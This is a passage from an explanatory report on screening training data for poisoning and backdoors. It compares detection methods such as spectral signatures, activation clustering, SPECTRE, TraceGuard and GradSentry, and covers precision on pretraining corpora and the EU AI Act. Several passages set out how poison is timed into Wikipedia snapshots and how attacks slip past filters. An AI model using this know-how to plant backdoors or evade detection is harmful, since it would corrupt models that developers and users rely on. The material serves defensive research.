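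High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

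One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official help in deciding which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

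A general-purpose language model is not a high-risk system in itself. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable of these models, but it doesn't mention data poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both articles.

### Genuine files that were malicious from the start

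Hashes and signatures can reveal a change only if someone hashed or signed the data before the change was made. If an attacker poisons a file before then, the hash or signature will match the poisoned version, and the file will pass these checks.

A hash check can't detect poisoning that happened before a file was published. For example, many developers train on official snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit articles shortly before a snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the damage. Even if volunteers corrected the live page minutes later, the snapshot would keep the bad version, and its hash would still match because this is the file Wikipedia published. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of articles in the English snapshot, ignoring the limits and bans that would stop many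 of them in practice. For other languages, the median was 8.2%.

Wikipedia could remove more malicious edits from its snapshots by holding each one for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimate that volunteers would catch about 90% of malicious edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from an attacker who makes each edit only once. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks reasonable to the people who review it.

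Most of the web has no reviewers. An attacker can publish a fluent page on a new site and leave it untouched for years. The page's hash will match, and an accurate lineage record will give its true address and the date the crawler collected it. The developer can discover that something is wrong only by examining the content or hearing about the site from someone else.

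## How do statistical tests find poisoned examples?

Statistical tests flag examples that differ from others with the same label. They usually compare the examples' representations rather than the raw pixels or words. Each test relies on an assumption about where the poison will lie among the clean examples, and fails when that assumption is wrong. Researchers developed most of these tests for classifiers, where examples with the same label should be alike.

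### Distance from the class average

The simplest test averages the representations of all examples with a given label and removes those farthest from the average. It assumes that poisoned examples are unusual for their label, as a picture of a truck labelled "deer" probably would be. But clean examples can be unusual too, and in a small class the poisoned examples can pull the average towards themselves.

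In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Peri, Gupta and colleagues tried this test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their clean-label poisoned images had representations close to that of a target image from another class. Removing the farthest 1% of each class caught only 395 of the 800 poisoned images. Against another attack, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images, the test caught 509 of 510 but also removed 9.1% of the clean images.

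### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

Peri and colleagues proposed a different test, which compares each example's label with those of the k examples that have the closest representations. If the label differs from the most common one among these neighbours, the test removes the example. For instance, an attacker might alter an image of a frog so that the model represents it like an aeroplane. Most of its neighbours would then be labelled "aeroplane", so the test would remove the image because its correct label, "frog", doesn't match theirs.

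The number k must be large enough that clean images outnumber poisoned ones among the k neighbours. More than twice the number of poisoned images should be enough. A developer doesn't know that number, but the researchers got good results with k between one and two times the size of a class. Their test caught 799 of the 800 poisoned images in the first attack and removed 0.6% of the clean ones. In the second attack, it caught all 510 and removed 4.3% of the clean ones. Each training set in that experiment had about 500 clean images and five poisoned ones, so the test removed roughly 21 clean images along with the five poisoned ones, and only about 19% of the images it removed were poisoned.

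These results depend on representations from models trained only on clean images. If a model has already trained on the poison, trucks with a trigger and the label "deer" may lie close to one another, and their labels will agree. The test also needs enough clean neighbours. It became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, although repeating the images in that class fixed the problem.

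### Harm to accuracy on trusted data

Developers can also train a model with and without a suspect example and compare the two versions' accuracy on data they trust. If the example lowers accuracy, they reject it. This method suits attacks that make a model worse overall, such as the 2008 attack on spam filters.

Testing examples against trusted data is a poor way to find backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out that the trusted data won't contain the trigger. Testing every example would also take about one training run per example. Testing whole batches would take fewer runs, but it could miss a backdoor like the one Clarke and colleagues created.

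The trusted data also has to be clean. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of a model that writes short descriptions of code. The model's score on clean test data changed by less than 10%, but its score on test data with the same share of poisoned examples as the training data rose by as much as almost half. A developer who took the training and test data from the same poisoned source would have preferred the model with the backdoor.

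### Activation clustering

A model can give a clean example and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a classifier learned to recognise speed-limit signs, but also to label a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign had a sticky note on it. The model's representations of the two kinds of image should reflect this difference, so activation clustering assumes that the poisoned examples in a class form their own group.

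The developer trains a model on the suspect data and collects each example's representation from the last hidden layer. For each label, the developer compresses each representation to ten numbers, then uses k-means to split the examples into two groups. K-means assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

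K-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the developer has to decide whether one is poison. One clue is the relative size of the groups. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a poisoned group's share of the class was usually close to the actual share of poison. The most reliable method was to train a second model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. The model mostly gave clean examples their recorded label, but it gave poisoned ones the label of the class they originally came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that got their recorded label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

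The researchers poisoned 10%, 15% or 33% of each class in a set of handwritten digits, and 15% or 33% of a class in a set of road signs. They also added an invented signature to positive film reviews and put them among the negative reviews, so that 10% of that class was poisoned. The method separated poisoned from clean examples with close to 100% accuracy in every case. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits instead gave only 58.6% accuracy at the lowest poison rate. However, the shares of poison were large, the triggers were obvious, and the researchers did not try to disguise the poison from their own test.

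### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published a different test in the same month. It assumes that the poison stretches the cloud of representations in one direction. A trigger is a very good predictor of the attacker's label, so training encourages the model to represent it strongly. The full algorithm is as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data. For one label, collect the representation R(xᵢ) of each of the n examples.
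2. Compute the average representation, R̄ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ), and subtract it from each one.
3. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
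5. Remove the 1.5m examples with the highest scores, where m is the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks the class could contain.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other labels, using the same trained model, then train a new model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, so that every example is a point in a plane. Four clean points lie at (0, 1), four at (0, −1), and two poisoned points at (5, 0). The average of all ten is (1, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean points to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The variance is (8 × 1 + 2 × 16)/10 = 4 horizontally and 8/10 = 0.8 vertically, so the main direction is horizontal. Each clean point scores (−1)² = 1 and each poisoned point scores 4² = 16. With m = 2, the developer removes three points, two poisoned and one clean.

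If the poison is moved to (0.5, 0), the average becomes (0.1, 0). The horizontal variance falls to 0.04 while the vertical variance is still 0.8, so the main direction becomes vertical. Each clean point then scores 1 and each poisoned point scores 0, so the developer removes three clean points and keeps all the poison. The other tests don't help either, because the poisoned points are closer to the average than the clean ones are, and k-means would separate the upper clean points from the lower ones.

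The less poison there is, the farther away it has to lie to turn the direction of greatest variance. If the poison lies at (a, 0) and makes up a share ε of the points, the variance is ε(1 − ε)a² horizontally and 1 − ε vertically, so the horizontal variance is larger when a² is greater than 1/ε. This means a has to exceed about 2.24 if two points in ten are poisoned, and 10 if only 1% are.

Tran and colleagues prove a general result of the same form. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in any direction, and let ε be less than one half. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a cut-off score with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The test works perfectly in the first example above,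 even though the squared distance is 25 and the condition requires 30.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, which they describe as 5% and 10% poison. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small shape. Before screening, the models in their main results gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of images with the trigger. One round of removal left at most 57 poisoned images, and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained only on clean data. The test did not work when the researchers applied it to raw pixels.

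The algorithm also discards many clean images. With m = 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to catch at most 250 poisoned ones, so its precision is below 7%. Losing the clean images did little harm to CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

### SPECTRE

The spectral test failed in the second example because the clean points varied more in another direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens in real data and proposed rescaling the representations before running the test.

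Suppose the clean points also vary slightly horizontally, with two each at (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1), (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), and the poison is still at (0.5, 0). The standard deviation of the clean points is 0.1 horizontally and 1 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by the matching standard deviation puts the clean points at (±1, ±1) and the poison at (5, 0). The main direction is now horizontal. Measured from the average of the clean points, each clean point scores 1 and each poisoned point scores 25.

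This rescaling, called whitening, requires the average and variances of the clean examples, but the developer has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE estimates them using methods from robust statistics, which are designed to keep a small share of bad points from changing the estimate much. The mathematical guarantee for these estimates assumes that the clean data follow a normal distribution, and it requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the representation's length. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, far too few for representations of 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to the directions with the most variation, keeping however many make the suspected poison stand out most.

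The final score is a compromise between an example's squared distance from the centre and its squared projection on the main direction. This helps when the poison lies in several directions, for instance because the attacker used several triggers.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10. In these tests they changed one pixel in each poisoned training image, either the same one every time or one of three. The last four columns show the attack success rate after retraining:

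| Pixels used as triggers | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral test | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

When an attack used one trigger and 125 poisoned images, the spectral test and clustering made it more successful, because they removed clean images and left most of the poisoned ones. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in nine experiments with clean-label poison, while the spectral test found no poisoned images in four of those experiments.

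The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering, because Hayase and colleagues removed a fixed number of images at random from the suspect group, whereas Chen and colleagues would have removed the whole group. For all three methods, Hayase and colleagues also based the number of images to remove on the true amount of poison, which a real developer would not know.

The spectral test's failure with one trigger and 250 images is surprising, because Tran and colleagues had removed at least three quarters of the poison in every test with 250 images from the same collection. The triggers differed, and some training details may have too. A developer can't choose the attacker's trigger, so good results with one trigger are only weak evidence that the test will work on another.

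### How the tests have fared since 2018

Attackers found ways around these tests early on. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks that got past filters based on nearest neighbours, training errors and directions of variation (*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, 2018). With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral test found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers ran it only on the class that contained the poison, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned.

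The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poisoned examples poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE's results also varied from one dataset to another when tested on an attack against a method for compressing datasets.

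Both of the 2018 tests are still in use. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the spectral test in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods again on small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger. AUROC in the table below is the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, if both are picked at random. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are averages over five runs:

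| Images | Poisoned share of dataset | Spectral test (AUROC) | Clustering (recall) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% |

In the last row, neither method was useful, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of images with the trigger. This is probably because there was too much poison in one class. The 10% is a share of the whole dataset, or 5,000 images, and Tamang gave them all the same label, so they made up half of that class. Tamang's version of clustering flags a group only if it contains at most 35% of its class, so it flagged nothing. The spectral test fails because the average lies halfway between two groups of equal size, which gives both groups similar squared projections. These tests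 can therefore fail when poison is very common in a class as well as when it is rare.

The spectral test's results also depend heavily on its settings. Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the test on nine attacks against code models, and the usual settings were not the best for six of them. In one case, with 5% poison, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time under the usual settings but only 4.3% under the best ones. Scoring examples on ten or more directions worked much better at 1% poison, while fewer directions worked slightly better at higher rates. No single setting was best in every case. The researchers picked the best settings after measuring how well each attack still worked, which a developer facing an unknown attack can't do.

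They also found that recall is a poor guide to whether a screen has stopped an attack. Across all their tests, the rank correlation between recall and the reduction in attack success was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 means that the two always rank the settings in the same order. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly, at 0.76. But in a test on the more recent model Qwen2.5-Coder with 1% poison, the attack still succeeded every time, even though the usual settings had caught roughly 96% of the poison and left a dataset that was 99.96% clean. As with the 250-document backdoor, the attack's success depends on whether enough poisoned examples remain.

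### TraceGuard and paired images and text

The clustering and spectral tests require the developer to train a model on the suspect data first, which is expensive for a large model. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead screens collections of images with captions or other text before any training, using public models that already encode images and text as representations.

It starts from something that an attacker can't easily give up. A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it towards the same behaviour, so they probably have something in common, such as a phrase or an odd pairing of one kind of image with another kind of text. TraceGuard takes six measurements of each example:

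- how similar its text is to the text of the examples with the most similar images
- how similar its image is to the images of the examples with the most similar text
- whether moving from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to different examples than moving in the opposite order
- how much less similar the example is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
- how often its most common phrase occurs in the whole dataset
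- whether deleting a phrase makes its text more like that of examples with similar images

A clean example can look strange on one of these measurements. TraceGuard therefore combines them into five rankings and counts how many place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a point in the rankings where this count drops and treats the examples above it as suspect. It then searches for phrases that are common in the suspect examples but rare elsewhere. This can catch poisoned examples that ranked lower and clear some clean ones. The developer doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

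Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against 19 attacks. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Of three other filters, the one that removed the largest share of poisoned examples uses a vision-language model to check whether each image matches its text. It removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, 13 of the 19 attacks worked at most 1% of the time.

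High recall did not always stop an attack. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poisoned examples cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the ones TraceGuard missed had been enough for the attack to succeed.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method, using full knowledge of how it works. For two of the attacks, TraceGuard still caught every poisoned example when they varied the wording of the poisoned text. Changing the images as well reduced recall to 1% for one of these attacks, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. This supports the idea that poison has to leave some shared trace. A third attack is a counterexample, because using two alternative wordings reduced recall to 12.7% and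 raised the attack's success rate after screening from 1.6% to 16.5%.

TraceGuard also removes data from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of each one that came from a single source and 20% of one that combined several sources.

TraceGuard also has trouble detecting rare poison. Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison for only one attack, and TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. Poison was far rarer than 5% in the 250-document study.

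## How well does screening work on the text used to train language models?

Poison is so rare in pretraining text that almost everything a screen flags will be clean, as in the earlier Olmo example. This remains true even with a smaller corpus and higher recall. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the 250-document study. A screen with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 248 of them, along with about a million clean documents. Its precision would be about 0.025%, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 4,000 flagged documents to find one that was poisoned.

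If π is the share of documents that are poisoned, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Half the flagged documents are poisoned when f(1 − π) equals rπ. For rare poison, this means that the false-positive rate can be no higher than the share of poison. Here that share is 2.5 in a million, so the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 2.5 in a million. The same screen looks far better on a small dataset with a lot of poison:

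| Share of documents poisoned | Precision at 99% recall and 1% false positives |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 92% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.00025% | 0.025% |

Most of the tests below use fine-tuning datasets with at least 1% poison, so their precision says little about pretraining.

Low precision is tolerable for a developer who discards everything flagged, but not for one who wants to know whether an attack happened, or to find the trigger and warn others. That developer could run several screens in a row and look only at documents that all of them flag. If the screens made unrelated mistakes, three of them would have a combined false-positive rate of one in a million and still catch 97% of the poison. But their mistakes are probably related, because more than one screen is likely to flag an odd but harmless page.

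### Quality filters

Quality filters like those the Olmo developers used would remove a page of random characters, but they don't check whether a statement is true or a program works.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on material that activists serve to real crawlers. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty text and code. Three people checked a sample of 322 for invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic, and found at least one of these defects in 68%. The researchers then ran the code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open project for training models on code. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. About two thirds of the sampled code files were defective, and the filters removed only 6.4%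 of the code files, so roughly nine in ten defective files must have passed.

The filters did better at first against tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the tarpit pages passed, but a small change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters select documents by format rather than by whether their content is correct.

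Some of this material has reached real datasets. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran such tools, and FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, contained one tarpit page. There is no evidence that these documents changed any model.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses an existing language model to measure how predictable each text is and removes the least predictable ones. It relies on a trigger or a forced change of subject making poisoned text read unnaturally. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on Hindi-language models, uses a common way of choosing the cut-off, which is to measure the perplexity of trusted clean sentences and flag any new sentence above their 95th percentile. By design, about 5% of clean text will exceed that cut-off, which would mean five million false alarms in the corpus of 100 million documents.

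Such a filter should catch the poison from the 250-document study, which contained random tokens, but it fails when the poisoned text is fluent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on poison hidden in training data meant to raise a model's benchmark scores. With the false-positive rate held below 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one benchmark and none for the other two. In all three cases, the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. For a benchmark made of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones.

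A second filter in the same study flagged responses that the model still predicted badly after some training on the poisoned data. It did even worse, with AUROC values of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. A value near zero means that the filter ranked almost every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Reversing the filter would have worked almost perfectly here, but a developer facing an unknown attack doesn't know whether to remove the text that the model predicts worst or best.

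ONION, a related method, applies the same idea to single words by deleting those that make a text much less predictable. It usually screens prompts sent to a finished model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ONION left the attack success rate above 80% in 11 of 16 cases. It performed worst when the trigger was a biblical style used throughout the prompt, probably because no single word was out of place. It also made the models' answers to ordinary questions less accurate.

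### Anomaly detectors and the crowdsourced test

Text anomaly detectors learn what normal examples in a dataset look like and flag the ones that differ most. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea tried three of them, along with a language model as a judge, on the data-leaking attack they had designed. The detectors work as follows:

- CVDD learns several vectors that summarise the typical themes of the dataset, and flags text that is far from all of them.
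- DATE trains a model on puzzles made from the text, such as spotting words that have been swapped, and flags text on which the model does badly.
- SIK converts each text's representation into a simpler pattern and flags patterns that few other texts share.

The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a set of mathematics problems. Each poisoned example was an ordinary-looking request for a question on some topic, followed by a sensible question. After removing duplicates, they ran each detector on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together. They set each detector to flag 2% of what was left, which is about the true share of poison, a figure a real developer would not know. The judge saw complete examples and assessed whether they suited the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy.

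Each cell below gives recall first and precision second:

| Method | Instructions only | Responses only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 38.8% / 36.9% | 14.3% / 13.6% |
| DATE | 40.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% / 1.7% |

Five of the ten settings found none of the poison. SIK's best result and the judge's precision were no better than chance, since flagging 2% of the examples at random would have given a recall and precision of about 2%. DATE's 40% recall is less impressive than it looks because, judging by the figures, it found two of only about five poisoned instructions left after the researchers removed many duplicates.

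CVDD was clearly better than chance when it examined the responses, but it would have left about 60 poisoned examples in the data. The researchers did not retrain a model on what remained. However, they found that one model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word with 50 poisoned examples, compared with 8.44% with 100 and 2.38% with none. So even the best filter in the test might not have weakened the attack.

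### Language models as judges

A developer can give a language model written criteria and have it score every training example. The model can interpret the content, so it should recognise harmful answers, obvious falsehoods and responses that ignore the question, even without examples of earlier attacks.

However, a judge usually checks one example at a time, and a request for an algebra question followed by an algebra question is harmless by itself. The harm comes from what a model learns from many such pairs, which a judge with a better understanding of mathematics would not necessarily detect.

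Language-model judges are also unreliable on errors that a careful person can see. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same criteria that their human reviewers had used for Poison Fountain. On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the human reviewers scored 0.92 with each other, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 with the reviewers. Better models may narrow this gap, since checking facts and code depends largely on ability.

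### Influence estimates

An influence estimate is an attempt to calculate how a training example affects the model, regardless of how the example looks. Training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts its training text badly. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights, that describes how the loss on that example would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient.

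If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. The simplest influence estimate multiplies the corresponding numbers in two gradients and adds up the results. For example, if an unwanted answer has the gradient (2, 1) in a model with two weights, a training example with the gradient (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it makes the unwanted answer more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) scores 0 and has almost no effect, while one with (−2, 0) scores −4 and makes the answer less likely.

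The classical formula adds a correction for how the gradients themselves change as the weights move:

influence = −gₜ · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training example, and gₜ is the gradient of the behaviour the developer cares about. The minus sign appears because this version measures the change in loss. H, the Hessian, is a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, H would contain a billion billion numbers, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

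Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, screened training data for models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the sentiment of the original, added toxic language, changed facts or introduced bias against a group, and the attacks needed no trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the suspect data, then approximated each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. They checked the most influential examples for the four kinds of distortion.

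Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. But poison made up 2.5% to 50% of the data, and at 50%, about half of the examples flagged at random would also be poisoned. The content checks were also designed for the same four aims that the attacks had. An attack with a different aim might still have a large influence, but the second step could pass it as clean.

Influence estimates also depend heavily on which behaviour the developer measures. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that answers science questions. The trigger led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts, and some clean examples contained the same trigger in other contexts. The researchers ranked the training examples with TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities from several points during training.

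Ranking training examples by their influence on the loss over the whole response scored 0.481 on a scale that summarises precision at different levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their influence on the score the model gave to the chosen answer reached 0.872. Using only the explanation that came with the answer gave 0.104, about the same as a random ranking. Removing the top 10% of examples in the best ranking and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

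The best measure required Li and colleagues to know which behaviour they were looking for. Their other three gradient methods did much worse, with none scoring above 0.221 on this backdoor. A developer who screens data before any incident doesn't know which behaviour to look for, so influence estimates are better suited to tracing poison after a model has misbehaved.

### GradSentry

GradSentry also uses gradients but doesn't require information about the attacker's aim. It relies on the assumption that a poisoned example trains the model on two things at once, the normal task and the link between the trigger and the planted response, so its gradient should spread over more directions than a clean example's.

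For each example, GradSentry calculates the gradient of the model's last layer, which turns the internal representation into a score for every possible next token. To save time, it keeps only one eighth of the rows and columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. It converts them into shares and computes their entropy:

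pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

This H is unrelated to the Hessian. It is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If there were only two directions, strengths of 9 and 1 would give about 0.47, while strengths of 5 and 5 would give 1. GradSentry plots the scores of all the examples, looks for two peaks and puts the cut-off in the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

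Zhao and colleagues tested the screening method on four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and four types of trigger. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the method caught all of them in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. Recall stayed at 100% when they varied the share of poison from 1% to 90%, and also when they tried to disguise the poison by diluting it with ordinary material.

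False alarms varied more. On four datasets with no poison, GradSentry wrongly flagged 0.06% of the examples in two, 0.58% in the third and 10.6% in the fourth. Two older methods that sort examples into clusters, GraCeFul and CUBE, made many more mistakes. GraCeFul discarded almost half of one clean dataset, and CUBE discarded 43% of another. A clustering method can find groups even when there is no attack, as k-means can on a clean class of images.

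Even GradSentry's best false-positive rate, 0.06%, is too high for the corpus of 100 million documents, where GradSentry would flag 60,000 clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on pretraining data, and its perfect recall may not carry over to documents without a separate question and answer.

### Filters for data that weakens safety

Some fine-tuning data makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when nobody intended it to. These examples look harmless to a person or a content filter, and an attacker could choose them on purpose, so methods for filtering them out are relevant to poisoning.

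*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses representations instead of gradients to find examples that push a model towards compliance. It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. The difference between the average representations of the two kinds of answer gives a "compliance direction". For each training example, *DataShield* then compares the response in the dataset with what the model would have produced itself, and measures how far the difference points in that direction.

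Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores reduced harmful answers, but it didn't restore the original model's safety. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 61.75% of the requests in one test. Filtering the examples first reduced this to 32.5%, compared with 11% before any fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) presents a separate method with the same name. It combines safe and unsafe directions from several models, and can hide a risky part of an example from training instead of deleting the whole example.

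In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 939,343 fine-tuning examples with those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. A strong jailbreak attack succeeded against one of these models 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% when they used all the data. When they instead removed the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. The gradient filter also beat the judge on the other two models.

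The researchers also tried a harder case. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although the training examples contain only code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in one model and 60.4% in another. This is evidence that gradients can show a connection that the text doesn't, but a filter with that accuracy would be far too inaccurate to find a few hundred documents among millions.

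### Why the results differ so much

GradSentry caught everything in its tests, while half the settings in the crowdsourced test caught nothing. The two studies have no methods in common, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the type of attack probably explains much of the difference. In GradSentry's tests, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, which a simple search for repeated phrases might also have found. The crowdsourced poison had no fixed output, and its responses were varied, genuine mathematics questions. Reddy and colleagues make a similar point about the insecure code, which has neither a trigger nor a fixed response for methods like GradSentry to detect.

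The share of poison is a less convincing explanation for the difference in recall, because GradSentry still caught all the poison at 1%, and the crowdsourced data had about 2%. But the share does have a large effect on precision, so precision figures from a dataset with 10% poison can't be expected to hold for a web crawl.

Trusted data can help, but GradSentry did well without any. A good guess about the attacker's aim helps more. Thota and Nilizadeh checked for the distortions they had planted, and Reddy and colleagues searched for examples resembling known unsafe responses. A developer can anticipate common dangers, such as harmful answers or malicious links. It is much harder to guess that an attacker wants a model to prefer one company or to leak other people's mathematics questions.

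### Checking answers against known facts

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues screened a model's outputs instead of its training data. They checked medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A claim that matches no link in the graph is suspect.

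According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. A knowledge graph check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, but this figure is not comparable with the share of poisoned documents that a data screen catches.

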